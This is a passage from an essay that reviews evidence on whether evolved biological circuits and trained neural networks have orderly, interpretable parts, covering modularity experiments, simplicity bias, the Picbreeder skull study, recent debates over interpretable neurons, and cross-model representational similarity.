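 Proofreading shows that an odd-looking mechanism can have a reason, not that most mechanisms have reasons people can grasp.

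Wentworth's stronger argument is that only a few designs work at all. Consider a cell that has to sense a signal outside it, although the number of receptors on its surface fluctuates. In one common design, receptors holding the signal activate messenger molecules inside the cell, and empty receptors deactivate them. This looks self-defeating. But let R be the number of receptors, s the share of them holding the signal, T the number of messengers and x the number of active ones. The level of x is steady when activation balances deactivation:

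a·R·s·(T − x) = d·R·(1 − s)·x

where a and d are the speeds of the two reactions. R appears on both sides and cancels. A cell with 20% more receptors reaches its steady level sooner, but the level is the same. A receptor that only activated messengers would report a stronger signal whenever the cell happened to have more receptors.

Alon also describes a brute-force search for chemical systems that lay out an embryo's body reliably even when cells make too much or too little of a signal. The systems that worked occupied only a few tiny regions of the possible range, and all used much the same mechanism. This can be reconciled with Payne and Wagner's finding that most functions can be performed by many structures, because they also found that requiring one circuit to perform several functions severely limits the choice. Reliability is a similar demand, since the circuit has to work under many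 conditions at once. So perhaps only demanding tasks force evolution into a recognisable design.

### The circuits missing from the textbook

Textbooks describe the mechanisms that biologists already understand. *Auxotrophic and prototrophic conditional genetic networks reveal the rewiring of transcription factors* (2022) reports that regulation by more than half of the estimated 304 candidate transcription factors in *E. coli* was still unclear, even though *E. coli* is one of the most studied organisms. Simple connections are also easier to detect than loops and complicated interactions, so the known part of the network may look tidier than the whole.

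Milo and colleagues took pieces of various sizes from the *E. coli* network and found feed-forward loops at about the same concentration in the pieces as in the full network. In random networks, the concentration fell as size grew. An incomplete map therefore need not create a false excess of these loops. But the pieces came from the part of the network biologists had already mapped, so the unmapped part could still be messier.

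Wentworth replies that some systems will remain unexplained until biology is finished, and that this does not make them opaque. That is fair, but the systems already explained are equally poor evidence about whether the rest can be explained. The search for embryo-patterning systems avoids this problem better than the textbook examples, because the researchers generated the candidates themselves and counted the failures.

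### Why the evolved circuit was a tangle

The circuit in the biologist's talk was a mess, which is odd if selection favours order. Nadav Kashtan and Alon found a possible reason, which Wentworth describes in *Evolution of Modularity*. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates on a computer by copying the circuits that gave the most correct answers and randomly changing the copies. When there was a single fixed goal, the evolved circuits worked but had no clear parts. *Facilitated Variation*, a 2008 follow-up, reports the same for a goal made of two XORs joined by an OR, which an engineer would build from three blocks.

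Kashtan and Alon then changed the goal every 20 generations, but kept its sub-tasks. For instance, the circuit might have to compute

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

for 20 generations and then the same thing with OR in the middle. A circuit with a separate block for each XOR can adapt by changing its last gate, while a tangled circuit may need changes all over. Under these conditions, modular circuits evolved. They also reached a given level of performance faster than circuits with a fixed goal, even though they had to change their behaviour every 20 generations.

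Wentworth concludes that modularity in a system evolves to match modularity in its environment. Bacteria that pursue different chemicals in different places, for example, have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. The ribosome's job, by contrast, hardly ever changes, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Yet the ribosome uses kinetic proofreading, which people understand well. So a system can lack clear modules and still work by a principle that can be explained briefly.

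The effect of changing goals depends on the details of the simulation, including the kind of mutation. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes a different model of gene networks, in which alternating goals failed to produce modularity under any combination of settings. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals lead to modular structure if mutations multiply the strength of a connection by a random number, but not if they add a random number to it. Multiplication leaves a connection near zero almost unchanged, so weak connections tend to stay weak. Gradient descent adds and subtracts, but in a network with several layers the size of each step also depends on the other weights along the path, so it is unclear whether the result for additive mutations applies.

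### Making connections costly

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, accept that changing goals can produce modules. They mention that bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks. But nobody knows how many natural environments change one sub-task at a time, or change often enough to produce modules. They tested a simpler explanation, that connections use energy and material.

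Their networks had eight inputs, like a tiny retina with four pixels on each side, and had to detect whether both sides contained an object. Each network received all 256 possible images. In 50 runs, selection depended on correct answers alone. In another 50, it also favoured low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Each run lasted 25,000 generations, and the goal never changed.

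Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a standard score, Q. A program divides the network into modules, using the best division it can find, and Q is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. If the modules are two equal halves, the share expected by chance is 50%, so a Q of 0.42 would mean that 92% of connections stay inside a half, and a Q of 0.18 would mean that 68% do.

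| | Performance alone | Performance and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers, median run | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Surprisingly, the networks that were also selected for less wiring performed better. Clune and colleagues suggest this is because they had fewer connections to get right. A separate search found perfect networks at almost every level of modularity, including many non-modular ones with a lot of wiring, so selection for performance alone does not favour the modular ones. But the perfect networks with the least wiring are all modular.

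Clune and colleagues also report a result that fits poorly with Wentworth's explanation. They tried a task without natural parts, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. Penalizing connections increased modularity there too, though less than on the two-sided task. A biologist who looked for parts of the task that matched those modules would find none. Some of the order in an evolved network may therefore reflect the penalty on connections rather than the structure of the world.

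Wentworth doubts that connection cost is the main cause in nature, for two reasons. If cost were a tight constraint, organisms should devote a large part of their resources to connections, and most don't, although the human brain may be an exception. Bacterial signalling molecules, for example, take few resources to make. Wentworth also thinks the mechanism needs a delicate balance, because too low a cost has no effect and too high a cost destroys useful connections, yet modularity is found throughout biology. The second reason is less convincing, at least for these simulations, in which cost influenced selection only 25% of the time. Clune and colleagues report that substantial changes to this figure made little difference.

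Both explanations can be true. Modularity was higher when Clune and colleagues combined a penalty on connections with changing goals than when they used either alone. Both explanations suggest that training an artificial network to perform well on a fixed task is not enough to produce modules, and that whether modules form depends on what else the training rewards or penalises.

### Fitting the world without finding its rules

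Hasson and colleagues also begin with evolution, but they stress that variation, inheritance and selection fit an organism to its surroundings without representing any principle of good design. On their direct-fit view, brains and artificial networks likewise learn to interpolate, meaning they respond to a new case based on how close it is to familiar ones.

Squaring numbers shows how well this can work. Suppose a system approximates the squares of numbers between 0 and 10 by storing some correct answers and joining them with straight lines, as a relu network can. Its largest error is 0.25 if the stored points are 1 apart, and 0.0025 if they are 0.1 apart. Someone who tested the system between 0 and 10 would say that it had learned to square. But for an input of 20, extending the last line with the 0.1 spacing gives 299 instead of 400. "It squares its input" is an elegant description of a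 system that only joins points with straight lines, and it is the kind of misreading Hasson and colleagues have in mind.

The feed-forward loop also arose blindly, and "it filters out brief signals" is a human summary of it. But in the model above, the summary follows from how the parts work, and it is correct for a signal of any length, including lengths the bacterium has never met. Blind optimisation can therefore produce a mechanism that a short description captures, so the blindness of the process is not a good argument against looking for one. Whether a description is a misreading depends on whether it holds for new cases.

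Connection density is a better argument for direct fit. The *E. coli* network has 1.2 connections per node, while the toy network that Hasson and colleagues trained has about 200 weights per unit. A sparse circuit in which each connection matters is much easier to describe than a dense one whose function is spread over thousands of connections. Alon's evidence mostly concerns sparse circuits, and applying it to large neural networks is the weakest step in Wentworth's argument.

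Direct fit is itself a candidate for a general principle. It applies to networks of many designs, and it predicts behaviour their designers did not build in. A network should answer well where its examples are dense and badly outside their range.

However, this principle is incomplete. Covering the numbers from 0 to 10 at intervals of 0.1 takes 101 examples. With two inputs it takes 10,201, and with ten it takes about 10^20, far more than any training set contains. An image has thousands of inputs, so networks can succeed by interpolation only because real images fill a tiny and orderly part of the space of possible images. Predicting success requires specifying that order and which inputs count as close together. Otherwise, every success can be called interpolation and every failure extrapolation after the fact. Different functions can also fit the same examples, as with the two XOR networks,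 so a further principle has to explain which one a system ends up with. One proposal is simplicity bias, a tendency of both evolution and training to arrive at simple solutions.

### Random wiring and a small model of the world

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank gives evidence for both sides. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, uses simple artificial networks to suggest how cells might process information, and begins with one whose internal connections are random. At each step, the activity x of its nodes changes according to

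x ← (1 − α)x + α·tanh(Wx + W_in·u)

where u is the current input, α sets the speed of change and tanh squeezes each sum into the range from −1 to 1. The connection strengths W and W_in are random and never change. Because nodes feed back into one another, their activity retains traces of earlier inputs, like ripples on a pond after several stones have fallen in. Training only fits a weighted sum that reads a prediction from the nodes.

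Frank built such a network with 20 nodes and gave it a signal made of three overlapping waves. It predicted the signal two time units ahead quite well using only 7 nodes, and a version that used all 20 was nearly perfect. The internal wiring was random, so studying it would reveal no design. Frank concludes that the details of a circuit's wiring may often have little to do with its function. But there is still a general reason the network works, which is that its feedback gives it memory.

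Frank's other example is a network that learned a recognisable method. Its task was to predict whether a fluctuating quantity would next go up or down. The quantity was a smoothed random walk, for which

next change = 0.2 × (new random step) + 0.8 × (last change)

The random step is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best guess is that the quantity will keep moving in the same direction. If the last change was +1, only a random step below −4 would reverse it. Frank trained a network with just 12 adjustable numbers on 25,000 random sequences. It started at chance and ended close to the best possible strategy, with an internal value that tracked the recent trend. Twelve numbers cannot store 25,000 sequences, so the network must have captured something about how the quantity changes. Frank calls this an internal model of the environment. The example is very small, though, and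 Frank chose it because the best solution was already known.

Frank's account also suggests that orderly wiring is most likely in large populations. In a small population, chance often outweighs a slight advantage, so selection does little to simplify a circuit that already works. Bacteria live in huge populations and have little room for surplus protein, so Frank expects their circuits to be more finely pruned than those of animals. This makes *E. coli*, Alon's main example, a favourable case for finding orderly wiring. Gradient descent resembles selection in a large population in that it responds to very small differences in performance. But a bacterium uses energy and materials to make every protein, which discourages surplus, whereas training does not discourage useless connections unless a network's designers add a penalty.

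## Evidence from inside trained networks

The experiments on simulated evolution suggest that training a network for performance alone will not give it tidy modules. But there is still reason to expect some order, because far more settings of a network's weights tend to compute a simple function than a complicated one. A search through the weights should therefore find simple functions more often, which would explain simplicity bias.

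### Counting the ways to be simple

A simple unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. If the two weights and the bias are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate exactly how often the unit computes each function of its inputs.

Multiplying w₁, w₂ and b by the same positive factor does not change when the unit fires, so only the direction of the point (w₁, w₂, b) from the origin matters. All directions are equally likely. Each of the four inputs divides the sphere of directions into two halves, one where the unit fires and one where it does not. The four boundary circles cut the sphere into 14 pieces, one for each function the unit can compute. A function's probability is the fraction of the sphere's surface that its piece covers.

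The area of a triangle on a sphere is proportional to the amount by which its angles add up to more than 180°. On this scale the whole sphere has an area of 720°. The piece for OR has angles of 45°, 45° and 120°, which add up to 30° more than 180°, so its probability is 30/720, or 4.2%. The piece for AND has one angle of 120° and two of about 35.3°, which gives 1.5%. The piece for "never fires" has four corners, and their angles add up to 199.5° more than the 360° of a flat four-sided figure, which gives 27.7%.

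| Function | How many of this kind | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Never fires, or always fires | 2 | 27.7% |
| Copies one input, or reverses it | 4 | 4.8% |
| OR, or its opposite | 2 | 4.2% |
| Fires only for (1, 0) or only for (0, 1), or the opposite | 4 | 3.5% |
| AND, or its opposite | 2 | 1.5% |
| XOR, or its opposite | 2 | 0% |

More than half of all random units ignore their inputs. But simplicity cannot explain the whole table, because OR is nearly three times as common as AND, although the two are equally simple. That gap comes from writing "off" as 0. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead, OR and AND both have a probability of 4.4%, and "never fires" drops to 10.8%, the same probability as copying an input. A single unit is too small to separate the effects of simplicity and input encoding.

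For larger systems there is a general result, which Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply to neural networks. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f. Then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of f, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The constants a and b depend on the kind of network but not on f (this b is not a unit's bias). If a is 1, making the shortest program ten bits longer lowers the limit on P(f) about a thousandfold.

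The bound requires the rule that turns weights into functions to have a short description, which is true of neural networks, since their formula fits on a line. It also requires that many settings of the weights produce the same function. Nobody can compute K exactly, so researchers estimate it, for instance from how well a compression program shrinks the list of outputs. The argument proves that if some functions are much more likely than others, the likely ones are simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues stress that it does not prove that any such bias exists.

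To see whether there is a bias, they sampled random networks with seven inputs that could each be 0 or 1, two layers of 40 relu units and one output. Such networks can compute nearly all of the 2^128 possible functions. If these were all equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different functions. Instead the same functions kept coming up, and all the frequent ones had low complexity. The function of rank r had a probability of about

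1 / (88.7·r)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1% of all random networks, and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely. The group found the same relation between probability and complexity in a larger network that sorted 1,000 photographs into classes.

Training does not draw weights at random, but Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent is about equally likely to end at any of the weight settings that fit the examples. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) tested the link between the bias towards simple functions and learning more directly, by changing the strength of the bias. Networks with tanh units lose much of this bias if their random starting weights are large. After training on simple targets, these networks made more errors on new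 inputs than networks with smaller starting weights. The bias also has to be steep to help, because the number of possible functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity and would swamp a mild preference for simple ones.

The direct-fit view did not explain which of the many functions that fit the examples a network ends up computing, and simplicity bias helps explain this. The bias does not stop networks from fitting random labels, and Valle Pérez and colleagues found that errors on new inputs rose with the complexity of the target function. Simplicity bias helps because most tasks people care about have some regularity.

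The same bound applies to how genes produce biological forms. Valle Pérez and colleagues mention that it predicts which shapes RNA molecules with random sequences fold into. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to protein complexes and a model of a gene network. Random mutations produce simple and symmetric forms much more often than complicated ones, so these forms can become common even if symmetry gives the organism no advantage. This weakens the case that selection explains the order in organisms, much as the neutral model of feed-forward loops did. The bound is still a strong example of a general principle, because one formula covers both RNA and neural networks, and nobody designed either to obey it.

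### A simple function with messy weights

The bias towards simple functions does not show whether people can read the weights that compute those functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled untrained networks with random weights. Many of these networks computed simple functions, but a researcher who inspected their weights would have found noise.

A network could compute OR with one unit and use a thousand others to calculate something complicated, which the last layer adds once and subtracts once, so that the output is still OR. Ordinary training would not remove the extra computation. There are probably also many more complicated ways than simple ways to compute OR with a thousand units. If so, the counting argument that favours simple functions also favours networks that are hard to understand.

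So Wentworth cannot rely on simplicity bias to show that trained networks have recognisable parts. For that, researchers have to look at the parts.

### Parts without reuse

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan et al., 2021) reports that trained networks often divide into clusters more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. As with motifs, this difference does not show that each cluster has its own function.

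Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether a trained network uses different weights for different sub-tasks, and whether it uses the same weights for the same sub-task wherever it comes up. They froze the network's weights and, for each sub-task, trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight, so that only the weights needed for that sub-task remained. They then compared the masks.

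One study of trained networks found plenty of specialisation but little reuse. In one test, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, and it used largely different weights for the two sums. A programmer would write the addition once and call it twice. The result makes sense because the two pairs enter the network through different connections, and gradient descent has no step that copies what one set of weights has learned to another. Engineers who want reuse usually build it in, as in image networks that apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture.

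Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, trained networks on small tasks using gradient descent with a penalty on long connections, and the networks separated into visible modules. Penalising connections therefore produces modules in training as well as in simulated evolution, where Clune and colleagues had shown the same effect. But engineers who build large networks rarely include such a penalty.

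It is also unclear what should count as a part of a network. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) tries to treat circuits as units of selection, on which gradient descent would act roughly as evolution acts on genes. It concludes that the predictions depend heavily on how one defines a circuit, and that this definition, which looks like a detail, is the real problem. Biologists could identify genes before they had a theory of gene networks, but interpretability researchers have no equally clear starting point.

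### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives striking evidence against the idea that trained networks are orderly inside. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one evolved without a target image and the other trained by gradient descent to copy the first one's picture.

Each network takes in the position of one pixel (its horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre) and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows the network's behaviour for every possible input. Nobody could show a language model's behaviour this completely. Researchers can also draw the activity of each hidden unit as a picture and see how the network builds the skull layer by layer.

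The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the software made altered copies of the networks that generated them. The networks started small and occasionally gained units and connections. Nobody set a target, and most visitors picked whatever looked interesting.

Kumar and colleagues then rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They built a second network with the same architecture, including the same mix of unit functions, and trained it from random weights to match the first network's image pixel by pixel. The two skulls look the same.

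The networks are very different inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. A single unit that computes e^(−x²) can produce this symmetry, because it gives the same value at x and −x, so anything the network builds from that unit alone is the same on both sides. Features of the skull appear once and shape the whole picture, with separate units for the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network has only 24 different unit pictures.

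In the trained network, only the output, an image of a skull, is symmetric. The 12 layers before it contain a patchwork of fine patterns, most of which look nothing like a skull. The network produces the left and right sides separately, and the two happen to match.

Kumar and colleagues also varied individual weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and another makes it wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the skull in ways that are meaningless to a viewer, and nearly always breaks its symmetry. They chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, but they also published all the others.

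They say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means the network handles one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, with several unconnected mechanisms. "Entangled" means things that ought to vary separately affect each other. They compare it to spaghetti code in which the same logic is pasted into many files.

A network can have order that is not visible in any single unit. For example, if one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q, each looks like a mixture, but adding and subtracting them recovers p and q. Kumar and colleagues think the trained network is unlikely to have such hidden order, because so much of its activity is fine-grained pattern unrelated to the skull. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on which units one looks at. As before, the evolved skull varied in meaningful ways and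 the trained one lost its shape.

Testing behaviour alone cannot tell the two networks apart, even if the tests cover every possible input. The difference appears only when someone changes the weights, as further training does.

### Why the evolved skull was tidier

Whether a network becomes orderly seems to depend more on the goal of the search than on the method. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder with particular Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues cite this result and, with good reason, don't conclude that evolution produces order and gradient descent does not. The result is also consistent with the logic circuits that evolved into tangles under a fixed goal and into modules under a changing one.

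The skull's ancestry suggests how this works. Its ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a face, and looked like a face before they looked like a skull. Each step built on what was already there. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the finished image, so it never had a simple symmetric image to build on. Kumar and colleagues suspect something similar happens in language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model that needs some arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly may develop a second, cruder version to use in calculus.

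The skull supports only limited conclusions. It is one picture, and the group analysed only two others in the same depth. Visitors to Picbreeder like symmetry, so they were in effect selecting for it over many generations, while the trained network's training included no such selection. The comparison also starts from images found on Picbreeder, which favours Picbreeder.

The most serious limit is that the trained network never had to generalise. It was trained on every pixel of the only picture it had to produce, so learning the two sides of the skull separately did not hurt its performance. A network that had to draw a million different skulls might do much better if it learned once that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it to future experiments. The skull example shows that gradient descent can reach perfect performance with a disorganised internal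 structure, but not how often it does so on the large and varied datasets that matter in practice.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. When asked to total 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 answered 9 in all three trials. When asked to total 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 in all three. This looks like two separate mechanisms for adding. GPT-4 gets both right, but that could mean either that it has one mechanism or that it has two that both work.

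Studies that look inside networks are more informative. Researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it learned to represent the state of the board without being taught to. But it seems to update the board with a large collection of narrow rules. Under one of them, roughly, if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. The actual rule of the game is the same for every square. Similarly, when researchers traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59, they found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer and another worked out the exact last digit. Combining the two is a sound method, though not one that schools teach, so some of what looks fragmented may be an unfamiliar way of dividing the work.

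### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Whether people can understand a network's parts depends on what they count as a part. By 2023, many researchers had given up on the obvious choice, the individual units usually called neurons. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

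The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity that overlaps with the others. Two neurons can hold three concepts this way:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that concept's pattern, adds the results and turns negative sums into zero. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as concepts rarely occur together. But a researcher watching the first neuron would see it respond to all three concepts.

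If networks work like this, the neurons are the wrong thing to study. Interpretability researchers therefore began to study features instead. To find them, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's activity using many more features than there are neurons, with only a few active at any time.

### Reading neurons again

Several groups argued in 2026 that researchers had abandoned neurons too early. In October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata took back a conclusion that Cammarata's own work on the original InceptionV1 studies had helped to establish. Cammarata now attributes the network's messy neurons mostly to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. The paper reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a version with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, whereas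 the earlier studies had found almost none. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they have in common.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, so a neuron with one job in each direction counts as two single-job poles. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

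Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally. The figure comes from preliminary audits, and it depends on how much weight one gives to weak activity and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for steam engines and for sea voyages in general. Whether to count these as one thing or three is partly a matter of taste.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons starting to detect related things as they develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The mixture would seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization and finds that it follows a predictable pattern across networks of different sizes. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car,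 while a larger one has many neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons would instead combine unrelated things. If other researchers replicate Cammarata's pattern, it would be a general principle.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

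This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another without contributing both at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread out, since researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow what is going on.

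A label that sounds right is not enough evidence, though. People can probably find a theme in any list of the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which the usual analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

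For that reason the best evidence comes from using the labels to make predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. From a description alone, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text rarely has anything to do with what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's activity with activity simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. They also found some polysemantic neurons, but these usually have only a few distinct roles.

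They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the model's neurons at every step raised the loss by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which removes one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder.

### How much the clean neurons explain

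Critics doubt that this work brings researchers much closer to understanding neural networks. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Part of the difficulty is the number of neurons involved. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 models and measured how many neurons each needs to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each word or piece of a word rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if each of these neurons had a one-line label,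 the explanation of a single step in the largest model would fill thousands of pages. The experiment does not test the 90% estimate, which is about what neurons do rather than how many are active.

The connections between neurons may also be harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. Neurons in different layers of a language model connect indirectly, by adding their output to a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, that later neurons read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as polysemantic, and add that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate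 through this limited space. As a result, two features that never occur together can appear strongly connected, and a researcher who read the weights directly would see a link that does nothing useful.

A fractured network can also have clean neurons. The narrow Othello rule about A4, B4 and C4 would make an excellent label for a neuron, because it is short and predicts exactly when the neuron should fire. A network could consist entirely of such neurons, each with one obvious job, and still have no single place where it applies the rule of the game. Kumar and colleagues studied whether the pieces form a tidy design, while Cammarata's evidence is about whether people can interpret them. There is now fairly good evidence that people can interpret many of the pieces of large language models, but nobody has measured across a whole model whether those pieces add up to one method for each task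 or hundreds of overlapping ones.

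## Comparisons of separately trained networks

What a researcher finds inside one network could be an accident of its random starting weights. If the same thing appears in a network that started from different random weights, it is unlikely to be an accident and may hold for many networks. Universality is the claim that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms or similar representations, which are the patterns of internal activity that encode inputs. Wentworth expects networks trained on data from the same world to resemble each other, which is one version of this claim.

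Separately trained networks can also agree because they were made in similar ways. Most language models learn from largely the same web pages, and most are transformers, the standard design for such models, trained with similar versions of gradient descent. They would resemble each other to some extent even without a general principle. Biologists have the same problem with related species, which may share a feature only because they inherited it. Agreement is therefore better evidence of a general principle the more the networks differ in their data, design and training.

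### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can't simply compare two networks unit by unit, because the units in a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Researchers can instead compare which inputs produce similar activations in each network.

One common measure compares two networks, A and B, on the same n inputs. For each input, it lists the k other inputs that produce the most similar internal activity in network A, and does the same for network B. The score is the fraction of inputs on one list that also appear on the other, averaged over all n inputs. It is 1 if the lists always match and 0 if they never overlap.

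Suppose there are six inputs, each network encodes an input as a single number, and k is 2.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 1 |
| horse | 3 | 9 | dog, cat | car, bus | 0 |
| car | 10 | 10 | bus, train | horse, bus | 0.5 |
| bus | 11 | 14 | car, train | train, car | 1 |
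| train | 14 | 15 | bus, car | bus, car | 1 |

The average is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Network A separates animals from vehicles, while network B seems to arrange things by size, which puts the horse next to the car.

A score of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated networks would score 0.4 on average. Each input on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance, here 2 in 5, of being on the other. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the chance level is only about 0.01. The measure also ignores exact distances, so multiplying all of network B's numbers by a thousand would not change the score.

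### Vision models and language models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues used this measure to argue for a broad kind of universality. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched on average, but this is about sixteen times the chance level. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more.

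Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind both pictures and text, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested three reasons for this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, large networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks' bias toward simple solutions narrows the choice further.

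They also showed how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things that don't. With enough data, the similarity such a network assigns to x and y approaches, apart from a constant,

log [ P(x and y together) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

If bread and butter each appear in 10% of scenes, chance predicts that they appear together in 1%. If they actually appear together in 4%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.04/0.01), or about 1.4. If they appeared together in only 1%, it would be 0. A network trained on photographs of these scenes and a network trained on descriptions of them would learn the same values, provided each scene had exactly one photograph and one description.

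Real pictures and texts don't match up so neatly, because one picture can have many captions and some ideas, such as a belief in freedom of speech, can't be photographed. Huh and colleagues accepted that such differences limit convergence, and left open whether a score of 0.16 meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. They also mentioned a social explanation for convergence, that AI researchers favour similar designs and often want their systems to resemble people.

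### How the result depends on the measure

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines how much of the convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Some measures, such as the popular centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the inputs instead of only the nearest neighbours. If two unrelated networks each describe n inputs with d numbers, their CKA is above zero and grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wide networks can look alike even when they have nothing in common.

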